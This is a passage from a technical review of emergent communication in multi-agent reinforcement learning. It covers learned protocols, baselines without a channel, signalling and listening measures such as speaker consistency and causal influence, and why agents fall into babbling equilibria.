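An agent that knows whether its partner's digit is odd or even can always win the term worth 2, and the other term averages zero. An agent that knows only the partner's colour can be sure of just the term worth 1. Knowing both adds nothing on average, because the best total is then 3 half the time and 1 the other half. The best bit to send is therefore the digit's parity. A pair that has settled on colour earns half as much and is stuck, because if the speaker switches to parity while the listener still decodes colour, the listener's average reward falls to zero.

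DIAL with a shared network found the optimal protocol. RIAL fluctuated around poorer ones, and the team without a channel stayed at zero. This is good evidence for the first claim, although agents trained with reward alone, as RIAL used it, did not reliably pick out the right fact.

In multi-step MNIST, each agent has to name its partner's digit after five steps, sending one bit per step. The fifth bit arrives too late to use, so four bits must distinguish ten digits, and the agents get no reward until the final guess. RIAL failed to learn the game. DIAL learned a binary code with a different pattern for each digit. The gradient from the final guess passes back to each earlier bit separately, whereas a RIAL speaker has to find useful combinations of bits by trial and error.

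The results of the 2016 games therefore strongly support richer feedback, at least for Q-learners, which have particular difficulty starting a protocol from reward alone. Gradients do not guarantee an improvement in actor-critic systems, as ACCNet's routing results showed. The claim that nobody has to design a protocol also needs qualifying. Foerster and colleagues did not design a code, but they did a good deal of tuning so that one could form. They chose the size of the channel, found noise on it essential, and set that noise at 0.5 in multi-step MNIST instead of their usual 2.

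### Fitting the code to the channel

Engineers usually handle noise with an error-correcting code that delivers any string of bits reliably, and leave the meaning of the bits to the users. *Effective Communications* (Tung, Kobus and colleagues, 2021) compared this approach with letting agents learn the code and the behavior together. In its task, a guide sees a grid with a treasure in it but cannot move. A scout can make any of 16 moves but sees only the guide's signal, which uses a noisy channel seven or ten times per move. The reward is 10 for reaching the treasure and −1 for every other step.

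For the separate design, Tung and colleagues first trained one agent to find the treasure with no channel involved. They then encoded its moves with the (7,4) Hamming code, which turns four bits into seven and corrects any single flipped bit. One version assigned codewords to moves at random, and another assigned them by hand so that similar moves had neighboring codewords. In the joint design, the guide and the scout learned from their common reward, each treating the other as part of the environment, and no gradient passed through the channel.

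The jointly trained pairs needed fewer steps than either version of the separate design on channels that flip bits, add Gaussian noise, or have occasional bursts of interference. Their advantage was larger with bursts than with steady noise. Under the Hamming code, each move corresponds to eight of the 128 strings the scout could receive. The learned mapping divided the strings among moves very unevenly, and it tended to limit the harm from errors. In one example with a 20% chance of flipping each bit, two errors led the scout to move one square diagonally instead of two squares straight, which still took it towards the treasure. Under the hand-assigned Hamming code, channel errors at one point gave the scout a very different move from the best one, which added a step, but at another point its move was similar to the best one despite two errors.

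On the channel that flips bits, Tung and colleagues also computed the shortest path directly and sent those moves with the same Hamming code. The scout did better this way than under any learned scheme, joint or separate, which they blame on the limits of their Q-networks and the difficulty of learning amid noise. The experiment shows that joint training beat a learned controller with a standard code on that channel, but it does not show that the code limited the separate design, since the same code with better moves outperformed joint training. With Gaussian noise, the best scheme of all was a jointly trained pair whose guide could vary its signal continuously.

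Their second experiment removes the grid, so a weak controller can no longer explain the difference. A transmitter sends a block of bits over a noisy channel, a receiver reconstructs it, and the transmitter's reward is higher the more probability the receiver gives to the correct block. On average, the learned schemes beat the Hamming code by these margins:

- 1.24 decibels with DDPG, which follows the slope of a critic;
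- 2.58 decibels with REINFORCE;
- 3.70 decibels with an actor-critic method.

A difference of 3.70 decibels is a factor of about 2.3 in signal power. REINFORCE and the actor-critic method differ only in the baseline subtracted from the reward, so the baseline alone accounts for the 1.12-decibel difference between them. Some of the gain may come from the learned transmitters being able to send any real values within a power limit, while the Hamming code used two signal levels. The learned system took 323 microseconds to encode and decode, about 13% longer than the 286 microseconds the Hamming code took.

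Channels can also delay messages. Gao, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Communication Gain and Delay Cost Under Cross-Timestep Delays*, built an actor-critic system for messages that may arrive several steps after they are sent. Each agent predicts how much a teammate's message would help, compared with getting none, and subtracts a penalty for how the delay would distort its choice of action. It requests the message only if the result is positive. Speakers add predictions of what they will see later, so that the message is less out of date on arrival. In navigation, predator–prey and StarCraft tasks, the system had higher mean performance than the other communication methods at all the delay ranges tested, and it stayed competitive without delay. But Gao and colleagues decided in advance that messages should include predictions, and built a component to make them. Tung's guide and scout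 had to learn their code from reward, so they are better evidence that end-to-end training itself adapts to a channel.

### Sending nothing, sending everything

Outperforming another communication method is weak evidence that communication itself helps. Comparison with a team that has no channel measures that benefit directly. Adding a team that shares its raw observations shows how much of the benefit comes from having the information rather than from learning what to send.

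Zhao, Jha and colleagues (2026) ran both comparisons in *HiComm*. In this design, a listener picks a topic and then a teammate, and the teammate picks one relevant entry from its own observation and sends it unaltered. The competing methods CACOM and T2MAC send learned vectors. HiComm trains these choices and the action policy in one backward pass, using straight-through Gumbel-softmax for the discrete choices. The loss also includes a temporary term that favors choices that fill gaps in the listener's view, so task reward is not the only training signal.

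The results below come from a simulated attack on a computer network by six agents, and from a football drill with three learning attackers. Zhao and colleagues trained every method twice, once with IPPO, where each agent's critic receives only that agent's observations, and once with MAPPO, where the critic is centralised.

| What agents exchange | Network, IPPO | Network, MAPPO | Football, IPPO | Football, MAPPO |
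|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,436 | 990 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| CACOM vectors | 1,517 | 1,692 | 0.73 | 0.83 |
| T2MAC vectors | 1,623 | 1,554 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| HiComm entries | 1,527 | 1,941 | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| All observations | 1,763 | 2,110 | 0.79 | 0.89 |

Agents did better with any kind of communication than with none, and sharing everything beat every learned scheme. Zhao and colleagues found the same in the three StarCraft scenarios they tested. The learned schemes save bandwidth. In the network task, each agent received about 8,400 kilobytes per episode under full sharing, compared with about 140 under T2MAC, 40 under CACOM and 8 under HiComm. These figures favor learning a protocol only if bandwidth is limited.

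They also weaken the claim that not having to design a protocol is an advantage. HiComm fixes the form of the message and trains agents to choose whom to ask and what to ask about, and it beat both free-form rivals in nine of ten settings. Learned vectors can in principle represent the same entries and more, but the rivals evidently did not learn to do this as well.

Sharing everything gives agents the most information, but it does not always lead to the best performance. In *Towards Language-Augmented Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Toquebiau, Jun and colleagues (2025) found that agents sending raw observations in a predator–prey game did worse than agents sending short descriptions of the prey they saw. They attribute this to the lack of compression. Raw observations contain at least as much information as the descriptions, but the listener has to learn which parts matter with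 limited training.

The same study includes a plain end-to-end system, in which agents send messages of two numbers and learn what to send from the listeners' gradients. On all five tasks, with seven runs each, the team with no messages performed worst. In one task, agents know only their partner's destination, not their own, so they are bound to do worse without messages. In the other four, messages help but aren't strictly required. Every agent had its own parameters, so parameter sharing doesn't complicate the comparison.

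### A protocol shared across tasks

Multi-task Communication Skills (MCS), a 2025 system by Zhu and colleagues, uses one encoder for several tasks. It tests whether training can find a message format that works for many tasks, which is a broader claim than finding the right message for one. Each message has ten numbers. An attention layer scores how much each pair of agents should communicate, and a mask removes messages that score below a threshold. In the policy network, the listener uses the remaining messages to weight parts of its own observation, so the messages mainly direct its attention within what it already sees.

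The encoder gets gradients from the policies and critics, and also from a prediction network, used only during training, that learns to infer the agents' actions from the messages. These additional gradients train the encoder to include information about what agents are about to do, even when doing so does not increase the reward.

Zhu and colleagues tested MCS on groups of related tasks. In AliceBob, one agent collects a diamond or food while another stands on the matching button or key. The other groups are StarCraft battles and football drills. They compared MCS with four methods that don't use messages: DT2GS and RIT, which also train on several tasks at once, and MAT and HMASD, which train on one task at a time. The table gives average win rates.

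| Method | AliceBob, 2 agents | AliceBob, 3 agents | StarCraft Marines | StarCraft Stalkers and Zealots | Football |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCS | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| DT2GS | 0.04 | 0.52 | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| RIT | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.22 | 0.43 | 0.05 |
| MAT | 0.62 | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.45 |
| HMASD | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.02 | 0.33 |

MCS is the only method that does well everywhere, though RIT narrowly beats it on the smaller AliceBob tasks. On the larger ones, RIT averages 0.83 with a standard deviation of 0.41 over six runs, which is what five perfect runs and one complete failure would produce. On Marines, MCS ties with DT2GS but takes 23 hours to train instead of 7. Marines is the only StarCraft group where a method without communication matches MCS. It also has the highest tuned threshold of any group, 0.9, so MCS discarded all but the highest-scoring messages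 there.

MAIC and TGCNet, two single-task methods that communicate, averaged no more than 6% in any AliceBob or StarCraft group, well below most of the methods that don't communicate. Having a communication channel therefore explains very little of the ranking. Zhu and colleagues suggest that in AliceBob, the two methods make poor use of the rare successful episodes.

The ablations don't show how much the messages contribute, because Zhu and colleagues never removed the messages while leaving the rest of MCS in place. Removing either the mask or the prediction network slowed learning or lowered the win rate, and removing both lowered the win rate substantially. The sensitivity tests offer some indirect evidence about the messages, since a threshold of 0.9 tended to hurt performance compared with 0.5 or 0.7. The closest comparison to a version of MCS without messages is DT2GS, which also uses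 Transformers but differs in other ways, such as having a component that splits each task into subtasks.

### Other explanations for the gains

Parameter sharing can improve performance in a way that is easily mistaken for the effect of a communication channel. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026) measures the effects of sharing observations and sharing parameters separately in a predator–prey game trained with PPO. Sharing observations raised rewards, because agents can catch the prey only if it is within their range of view. Sharing policy parameters also raised the median reward and made runs more consistent, even though agents passed each other no information about the current game. A fair baseline without communication therefore has to share parameters whenever the communicating team does, as it did in the 2016 games.

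The critic matters just as much. In Zhao and colleagues' football drill, a silent team with a centralised critic scored 0.79, the same as a team with individual critics that shared every observation. In the network task, adding HiComm raised the score by 91 points under IPPO and 951 under MAPPO, largely because the silent MAPPO team did so badly. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the gain comes from the message protocol, not the critic, since the ranking of methods stays much the same when the critic changes. In the network task, however, changing the critic moves T2MAC from first to last among the learned schemes.

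Communicating agents also tend to have bigger networks, because the channel adds encoders and attention layers. Zhao and colleagues control for part of this by giving silent agents the same message slots filled with zeros. The effect of extra training objectives is harder to separate from the effect of communication. Toquebiau and colleagues found that agents trained to describe their observations did better than ordinary silent agents even when they never sent the descriptions. The objective had improved their internal representation of the game. The prediction network in MCS could have a similar effect.

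Researchers can also remove communication in more than one way. In *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026), the "no communication" agents act without the channel, but the learner still optimises their policy with it. As the paper notes, this tests whether a policy trained with messages still works without them. A team trained without the channel might have found another solution, such as staying closer together, so removing the channel only when agents act can make messages look more necessary than they are.

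The choice of task can matter more than any of this. In *Universally Expressive Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Morris, Barrett and Pretorius (2022) tested six communication designs, five of them actor-critic, with shared parameters. The Q-learning design, DGN, solved every episode of a medium-difficulty traffic game but only 1.4% of episodes in a predator–prey game. TarMAC, an actor-critic design with attention, solved 99% of episodes in an easy version of the traffic game and 6% in the medium one. Wittner's review also found no method that was best in general.

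Morris and colleagues also show how easily agents can succeed without communicating at a task that is supposed to require it. They built a box-pushing game in which robots must work out whether they are holding a small or a large box, and chose layouts that ordinary message passing can't tell apart. Agents using several standard designs still cleared more than half the boxes by learning to alternate between the two kinds of push, which moves either box every second step. In another game, where four drones have to spread out to find a target, giving each drone an identification number cut CommNet's average search from 11.5 steps to 9.8 without changing how it trained its messages.

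Even the switch riddle is partly solvable without the switch. With three prisoners and six days there are 729 equally likely schedules, and in 540 of them everyone has visited by the end. A visitor who always makes the announcement on day six, without any communication, earns about 0.48 on average, which is 65% of the 0.74 that a player who could see everything would earn. Tung and colleagues note that in earlier work on noisy channels, where two agents had to step onto a goal square at the same moment, agents trained without communication would have earned more than agents using the published communication scheme did.

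## How can one tell whether the messages change what anyone does?

To find out what agents do with messages, researchers have to examine the messages and actions themselves, because a reward comparison can only show whether a team with a channel does better. Lowe and colleagues did this for agents trained with the combined loss and found that a sender's messages can predict its own actions well but have almost no effect on the receiver.

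### Signalling and listening

An agent shows positive signalling if its messages depend statistically on what it observes or does. Formally, over an episode, its sequence of messages is not independent of its sequence of observations, or not independent of its sequence of actions. An agent shows positive listening if some message m from another agent changes its behavior compared with an empty message:

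‖π(o, m) − π(o, 0)‖ > 0

Here π(o, m) is the agent's policy given observation o and message m, 0 is a vector of zeros, and the double bars denote a distance between the trajectories the two policies are expected to produce.

Lowe and colleagues call both definitions very loose because most agents with a communication channel will meet them to some degree. In *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods*, Cope and Schoots (2021) propose a stricter definition of listening, "positive listening with sensitivity s", which requires that at least s other messages in the vocabulary would each have led the agent to a different action. But these definitions only sort agents into those that listen and those that don't, so comparing systems requires a numerical measure.

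### Two measures worked by hand

Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, introduced speaker consistency (SC) as a score between 0 and 1 for signalling. Lowe and colleagues use an unscaled version, the mutual information between an agent's message m and its own next action a:

SC = Σ p(a, m) log [ p(a, m) / (p(a) p(m)) ], summed over actions and messages

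In this formula, p(a, m) is the share of rounds in which the agent sends m and then does a. SC is zero if message and action are unrelated, and it grows as the message removes more of the uncertainty about the action.

Suppose two agents each pick action 0 or 1 after one of them has sent the other a symbol, also 0 or 1. The speaker picks each action half the time and sends the matching symbol in 90% of rounds. Each matching pair then makes up 45% of rounds and each mismatched pair 5%, so

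SC = 2 × 0.45 × log(0.45/0.25) + 2 × 0.05 × log(0.05/0.25) ≈ 0.53 − 0.16 = 0.37

A symbol that always matched would give log 2, or about 0.69. The listener plays no part in the calculation.

One way to measure listening is to put the listener's next action into the same formula in place of the speaker's. Jaques and colleagues call this instantaneous coordination. It needs only a record of play, but it measures correlation. The causal influence of communication (CIC), which the two groups developed at about the same time, needs an intervention. The experimenter takes one round, holds the listener's observation o fixed, feeds it each possible message in turn and reads off its action probabilities. For that round,

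CIC = Σ p(m) p(a | o, m) log [ p(a | o, m) / p(a | o) ], summed over actions and messages

where p(a | o) is the average of p(a | o, m) over the messages, weighted by p(m). The final figure is the average over many rounds.

If the listener picks 1 with probability 0.8 after symbol 1 and 0.4 after symbol 0, and both symbols have equal weight, its average probability of picking 1 is 0.6. Symbol 1 contributes 0.046 to the sum and symbol 0 contributes 0.041, so CIC is about 0.09. If the probability were 0.6 after either symbol, every logarithm would be log 1, so CIC would be zero. The table pairs the same speaker with four different listeners.

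| Listener | Speaker consistency | Instantaneous coordination | CIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks 1 in 60% of rounds, whatever the symbol | 0.37 | 0 | 0 |
| Picks 1 with probability 0.8 after symbol 1 and 0.4 after symbol 0 | 0.37 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Copies the symbol in half the rounds and inverts it in the rest, depending on its own observation | 0.37 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Ignores the symbol, but sees what the speaker sees and picks the same action | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0 |

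Speaker consistency is the same for all four. Instantaneous coordination does not detect the listener that sometimes copies and sometimes inverts, because the two responses cancel when averaged over rounds, a weakness Lowe and colleagues point out. The last listener shows that the measure is also not sufficient evidence of listening, although they list it as such. Two agents that react to the same facts will produce correlated messages and actions with no influence between them. Li and colleagues' predator–prey game has the same problem, because they measure listening by how well a classifier can predict an agent's action from the messages it received. Two predators that see the same prey may both move towards it without reading any messages.

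CIC also depends on the choice of p(m), which Lowe and colleagues' algorithm takes from the speaker's policy in that round. In the one-bit game with a perfect protocol, the speaker always sends symbol 1 when s = 1, so that symbol gets all the weight, p(a | o) equals p(a | o, m), and CIC is zero, even though swapping the symbol would reverse the listener's answer. Weighting all messages equally, as in the table, avoids this problem, but the result then describes how the listener would respond to messages it may seldom receive.

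### The matrix games

In Lowe and colleagues' main experiment, two agents each send one symbol and then play a matrix game. Each agent sees both payoff tables. A randomly chosen agent sends its symbol first, the other reads it and replies, and then both act at the same time. The agents can choose from 4 symbols in games with two actions per agent, 6 in games with four, and 10 in games with eight.

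The agents learned no protocol when the payoffs were the same in every round. When their interests partly coincided, each agent settled on a single action, so it had nothing to announce. Lowe and colleagues then drew every payoff afresh each round from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 3, so that neither agent could rely on habit to predict the other. Each agent was a two-layer network with separate linear outputs for the action, the message and the value forecast. The agents trained for 250,000 episodes on the combined loss, which weighted the message and value terms by 0.1 and the entropy term by 0.01.

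The agents showed the usual signs of having learned to communicate. In 2×2 games (two actions per agent), speaker consistency was 0.187 over the test games, compared with 0.001 for random messages. A plot of two trained policies showed one agent clearly signalling its next action.

Intervening on the messages led to a different conclusion. The minimum CIC value in the paper is the logarithm of the number of symbols, not zero, so only the amount above that minimum matters. In 2×2 games the minimum is 1.386 and the average was 1.408. CIC was within 2% of the minimum in 89.3% of those games, meaning that changing the message had almost no effect on the other agent's action. The same was true in 97.9% of 4×4 games and 99.9% of 8×8 games.

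Lowe and colleagues then retrained the agents with scrambled messages. Each agent still chose a symbol, but its partner received a random one, so the choice could not affect anyone's behavior or reward. They also trained agents with λ_c = 0, which leaves the message output at its random starting weights, and agents with a separate network for messages. The table gives speaker consistency for each version.

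| Training | 2×2 | 4×4 | 8×8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.202 | 0.510 | 0.541 |
| Messages scrambled before delivery | 0.198 | 0.487 | 0.597 |
| Message output untrained | 0.171 | 0.428 | 0.686 |
| Separate message network | 0.028 | 0.124 | 0.020 |

Scrambling the messages made no detectable difference, so their usefulness cannot explain why they correlate with the actions. The correlation depends on the layers that the message and action outputs share, and it occurs even without training the message output.

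The action output is linear, so it can only choose the right action if the last shared layer separates the inputs that call for different actions. The message output is also linear in that layer. Suppose inputs that call for action 0 produce the features (1, 0), and inputs that call for action 1 produce (0, 1). A message output with independent random weights gives each of four symbols one score for the first kind of input and an unrelated score for the second. If the agent sends the symbol with the highest score, the two kinds of input get different symbols for three in four random draws of the weights on average, and the message then determines the action. In real networks, the features are less cleanly separated and the agents sample their symbols, so the message predicts the action less reliably.

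Lowe and colleagues checked this explanation by plotting the last layer's activations for 100 games. The points were grouped by the agent's action in the shared network but not in the separate message network. Lowe and colleagues write that speaker consistency "completely disappears" with separate networks. That is a little too strong, because it was still 0.124 in the 4×4 games, about a quarter of the normal value.

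Agents could still benefit from reading an accidental signal, so Lowe and colleagues also tested why the agents ignored it. They trained small classifiers to predict the opponent's action, with and without its message. Leaving out the message hardly reduced accuracy, because the payoff tables already contained most of the information. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against relying on speaker consistency, but weak evidence about how often agents fail to communicate when they need to. Lowe and colleagues conjecture that the failure could arise whenever messages and actions share layers, which is common, but they don't claim that it is frequent.

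The result also holds for agents trained with A2C, an actor-critic method, in a repeated version of the game. These agents remembered the last five rounds and learned from the next five rewards. In 2×2 games, speaker consistency was 0.169 normally, 0.195 with scrambled messages and 0.016 with separate networks. The larger games showed the same pattern.

Signalling and listening can move in opposite directions. In *Learning to Cooperate and Communicate over Imperfect Channels* (Weil, Ekinci and colleagues, 2023), four agents each saw a quarter of a handwritten digit and could exchange messages before naming it. Messages that collided on the channel were lost. As the channel shrank from unlimited to eight slots, the scaled mutual information between messages and the speaker's own actions rose from 0.66 to 0.83, but the rate at which agents corrected a wrong first guess after receiving messages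 fell from 0.26 to 0.14. The correction rate probably fell because 1.23 messages per step were now being lost, not because agents had stopped reading those that arrived. The team's return also fell, from 0.94 to 0.83, so a study that reported only signalling would have recorded an improvement.

### Higher reward and silenced channels

Lowe and colleagues treat a higher reward after adding a channel as sufficient evidence that agents use it. Lazaridou and Baroni (2020), in *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era*, are rightly more cautious, because the reward may rise due to the channel's extra capacity rather than the messages. An extra training objective may also raise the reward, as it did for the silent agents of Toquebiau and colleagues.

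Agents may be using their messages even if scrambling them leaves the reward unchanged. For example, two drivers can avoid a collision by announcing their moves or by always keeping right, and they may score the same either way. In the 2×2 matrix games, the reward was 1.43 with normal training and 1.42 with scrambled messages. The interventions were needed to show that the agents were ignoring their messages rather than using them as one of two equally good strategies.

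Another common test sets a trained team's messages to zero and looks for a drop in reward. This test can mislead because a network can behave erratically on inputs unlike those it trained on. Suppose a speaker always sends symbol 1, so its messages carry no information. The listener's network gives action 1 a base score of −2 and adds 3 when it receives symbol 1. The score is then 1, and a logistic output gives action 1 a probability of 0.73. With the message set to zero, the score is −2 and the probability falls to 0.12. The team may play far worse, even though the message removed was always the same. The formal definition of positive listening has the same flaw, since it also compares a message with a vector of zeros.

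*Reward-Independent Messaging for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still uses this test. It replaced trained agents' messages with either zeros or random values, found a significant drop in performance in both cases, and concluded that the agents had established meaningful communication. The random condition is better evidence, provided the random values resemble messages the agents normally receive.

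### Swapping in real messages

A message from another episode is a safer replacement because it has the usual form but the wrong content. Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, use such swaps to adapt signalling, listening and CIC to language models that pass each other internal vectors instead of text. They compare the receiver's accuracy when it gets the sender's message about the current problem, a message about another problem from the same test, or no message.

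A single accuracy figure can hide both harm and benefit from messages. On GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, the channel lowered the accuracy of the model Qwen3-4B by only 1.00 percentage point. Compared with silence, a message about the wrong problem lowered accuracy by 6.17 points, and replacing it with the right message recovered 5.17 of them. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the channel raised accuracy by 15.00 points. A message about another problem still raised it by 8.33 points, so more than half of the gain didn't depend on what the sender had worked out about the problem at hand. These estimates are rough because the tests used only 100 and 60 problems.

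Zhang and Emu also had the receiver write a message to itself, using the same amount of computation. On GSM8K, the receiver scored 2.00 points higher with its own message than with the sender's, a difference that could be due to chance. The content of the messages was useful, but nothing showed that it had to come from a second agent. Larger shifts in the receiver's predictions also didn't reliably mean higher accuracy, so CIC can't replace a measure of task performance.

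Swapping messages can also show clearly that the receiver uses them. In *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (2026), accuracy on a synthetic task rose from 8.6% to 72.9% with the right message, but was only 9.3% with a message from an example with a different answer. When the experimenters replaced the fact given to the sender, the receiver changed its answer in 89.4% of cases and chose the answer that fitted the new fact in 72.9%. This is stronger evidence than a drop in accuracy, because the receiver's answers usually changed to match the message's content.

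Other recent work still relies on correlation. *When Numbers Start Talking* (2026) had language models exchange numbers while playing strategic games, and found that a receiver's decision was associated with the numbers in roughly a third of the combinations of model, game and personality that it could test. Random numbers had no more effect than chance would produce, so receivers don't react to just any number. But in repeated play, earlier rounds could influence both the sender's number and the receiver's decision.

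The same names have also come to refer to different measures. *Wireless Communication Enhanced Value Decomposition for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures positive listening as the reward gained by enabling communication, and speaker consistency as the similarity between messages sent after the same kind of event. Neither number can be compared with those from the matrix games. *Emergent Language* (2024), a survey of 181 publications, reports that measures of this kind are less common than measures of what messages mean.

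### Checking a trained team

For a team whose weights are open to inspection, these studies suggest the following procedure:

1. Look at the listener's weights on its message inputs. If they are all zero, it cannot be listening. Other values settle nothing, since in the matrix games these weights were about as large as those on the payoffs.
2. Train two comparison teams from scratch, one without a channel and one with the same network but scrambled messages. The scrambled team has the same capacity, so a reward gap between it and the normal team points to the content of the messages, though the noise may also slow learning.
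3. Compare speaker consistency with its value in the scrambled team and with an untrained message output, not with zero. If messages are real-valued, group similar ones first. Weil and colleagues note that such messages are often unique, which pushes the scaled score to its maximum of 1 whatever the agents are doing.
4. Freeze the normal team and, at many points in play, swap in messages that the speaker sent at other times. Hold everything else that affects the listener's action fixed, including its memory, as Jaques and colleagues do.
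5. Swap every feature of the message that the listener can detect. In the digit task, agents that could choose only the size of their messages, with the content always zero, did better than agents with learned content and random sizes. A test that scrambled content alone would have missed that signal.
6. Examine the full range of effects as well as the average. Jaques and colleagues found that an agent's influence exceeded its own mean in less than 10% of time steps, because listeners responded only when a message was useful to them.
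7. Let some episodes continue after the swap and record later actions and rewards, since one-step CIC misses delayed effects. Lowe and colleagues suggest sampling a few messages over a limited number of steps to keep the cost down.
8. Run the test where the answer is known. Zhang and Emu require the measured effect of a swap to vanish when the receiver's access to the message is blocked, and when the replacement is the original message itself. If either check fails, the fault is in the test.

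## Why do agents often never begin to use the channel?

The listeners in the matrix games had little to gain from the messages they ignored, but agents also ignore messages in games they can't win without them. In *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues (2019) trained pairs of agents to add two digits when each agent could see only one. With task reward alone, none of their 50 pairs did better than a listener guessing without messages.

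Sending a message is useful only if another agent acts on it, and reading one is useful only if it depends on what the sender knows. Neither condition holds at the start of training. This creates the joint exploration problem, in which each agent has to try something new while its partner's behavior makes the attempt useless.

### The babbling equilibrium

In a babbling equilibrium, speakers send uninformative messages, listeners ignore them, and no agent can raise its own reward by changing its behavior alone. The one-bit game has a babbling equilibrium in which the pair wins half the time. The speaker can't raise that rate by sending informative messages while the listener ignores them, and the listener can't raise it by attending to uninformative messages.

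*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) explains why adding a free channel to a game always creates such a state. The agents can keep any equilibrium they had without the channel and add meaningless messages to it. Whether a better equilibrium also exists depends on how closely the agents' interests agree. In a classic result from 1982, the economists Crawford and Sobel considered a sender who knows a number between 0 and 1 and wants the receiver's action to be higher, by an amount b, than the receiver wants it to be. In equilibrium the sender reports only which of N intervals contains the number, and N must satisfy

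2bN(N − 1) < 1

At b = 0.1 the sender can distinguish at most two intervals, and from b = 0.25 upwards the only equilibrium is babbling. Agents with conflicting rewards may therefore be silent because they can do no better. Agents with a common reward and useful private information could always do better by communicating, so their silence is a failure of learning.

Babbling becomes more attractive if sending messages lowers the reward. In a small game from *Communicating via Markov Decision Processes* (2021), a sender holds one of two equally likely messages and can signal it only through its choice of action. Its two best actions earn 4 and 3, and the pair earns a further ζ if the receiver identifies the message. If the sender always takes the best action, the receiver has to guess, and the pair earns 4 + ζ/2 on average. If the sender uses a different action for each message, the pair averages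 3.5 + ζ, which is better whenever ζ is above 1. Independent learners can still end up babbling at higher values of ζ. While the receiver is guessing, the second action earns 1 less than the first and brings no benefit. Once the sender has dropped it, the receiver can't learn anything about the message from the sender's actions.

A direct penalty on messages has a similar effect. *Over-communicate no more* (2022) trained pairs of agents in a T-shaped maze with four different fixed penalties per message, and very few pairs learned to solve the task reliably. Introducing the penalty gradually avoided much of this problem, but by the time the penalty rose, the agents had settled on a protocol and rarely made it more concise.

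### The one-bit game near silence

The one-bit game is simple enough to follow the learning itself. The speaker sends a real number, +u if s = 1 and −u if s = 0, and the listener picks 1 with probability sigmoid(wm), where sigmoid(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). The weight u sets how strongly the speaker signals, and w sets how strongly the listener responds. The pair's chance of winning is the same for both values of s:

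J = sigmoid(wu)

The gradients are

∂J/∂u = w × J(1 − J) and ∂J/∂w = u × J(1 − J)

so each weight learns only in proportion to the other. If both are zero, neither moves. That point is a saddle, from which J rises in some directions and falls in others. Near it J(1 − J) is about 1/4, and adding and subtracting the two gradients shows what happens:

- u + w grows at rate 1/4;
- u − w shrinks at rate 1/4.

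With a learning rate of 0.01 and exact gradients, u + w grows by 0.25% per update, so it takes about 1,840 updates to go from 0.001 to 0.1. The reward stays close to 0.5 during that time, and an experimenter who stopped early would conclude that the agents could not learn the game.

If u and w are both positive, the speaker sends high numbers for 1 and the listener reads them that way. If both are negative, the pair uses the opposite code and wins just as often. The signs can also start out mismatched. A pair with u = 0.5 and w = −0.4 wins only 45% of rounds. Both weights then shrink toward zero, and the agents hardly communicate for a while. When u has fallen to 0.3, w reaches zero, and the pair goes on to learn the positive code.

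The saddle only delays learning, but weight decay, a penalty on large weights, can prevent it permanently. Suppose training subtracts (δ/2)(u² + w²) from J. Near zero, u + w then grows at rate 1/4 − δ. At δ = 0.1 the pair still learns and ends up winning about 89% of rounds. Above δ = 0.25 both weights shrink to zero from any starting point, so the agents end up not using the channel.

*Exact Solutions of a Deep Linear Network* (Ziyin, Li and Meng, 2022) proves a general version of this threshold for linear networks trained on squared error. With one hidden layer, the best solution sets every weight to zero if and only if the weight decay is at least as strong as the correlation between input and target. With two or more hidden layers, zero is a local minimum for any positive weight decay.

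Adding one weight v between speaker and listener shows why. J becomes sigmoid(uvw), and each weight's gradient contains the product of the other two, which are small. If all three are 0.1, the reward pushes each up by about 0.0025, while a decay of δ = 0.1 pulls it down by 0.01. Even with δ = 0.01, three equal weights below 0.04 shrink to zero. Real networks usually start with larger weights, but Ziyin and colleagues show that common initialisation methods can still put the weights in the range where they shrink to zero if the task's signal is weak.

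### Messages that are not worth reading

In the one-bit game above, both values of s are equally likely, so a listener without messages has no reason to prefer either answer, and following even a slightly informative message improves its odds. Now suppose s = 1 in 70% of rounds, and the speaker sends a symbol that matches s with probability q. A listener that ignores the symbol and always answers 1 wins 70% of the time, while one that copies the symbol wins with probability q.

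When messages are correct 60% of the time (q = 0.6), symbol 0 lowers the probability that s = 1 from 0.7 to 0.28/(0.28 + 0.18) ≈ 0.61, so the listener's best answer is still 1. The listener does best to ignore any message that is correct less than 70% of the time, and the speaker's reward then doesn't depend on what it sends. A speaker that improves from 50% to 60% accuracy therefore gets no extra reward. Its accuracy would have to exceed 70% by chance before honest signalling increased its reward.

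This threshold assumes that the symbols are equally reliable for both values of s. More generally, the listener should switch its answer on symbol 0 only if the speaker sends that symbol more than 7/3 times as often when s = 0 as when s = 1. A speaker that sent symbol 0 only when s = 0 would meet this condition even if it rarely sent the symbol. An untrained speaker sends each symbol about as often when s = 0 as when s = 1, so its ratio is close to 1.

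A listener trained by gradients doesn't switch instantly to its best response, so the message has some chance of being used. But the listener learns to always answer 1 much faster than it learns to read the symbol. Let its score for answering 1 be a bias plus or minus a weight w, depending on the symbol. When w is zero, the gradient on the bias is proportional to 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, and the gradient on w is proportional to 2q − 1. At q = 0.51, the first is 20 times as large as the second. Both gradients also shrink as the listener becomes more certain. In the version with real-valued messages, once the listener answers 1 with probability 0.95 whatever the message, the growth rate near zero falls from 0.25 to about 0.048, so a much smaller decay penalty is enough to close the channel.

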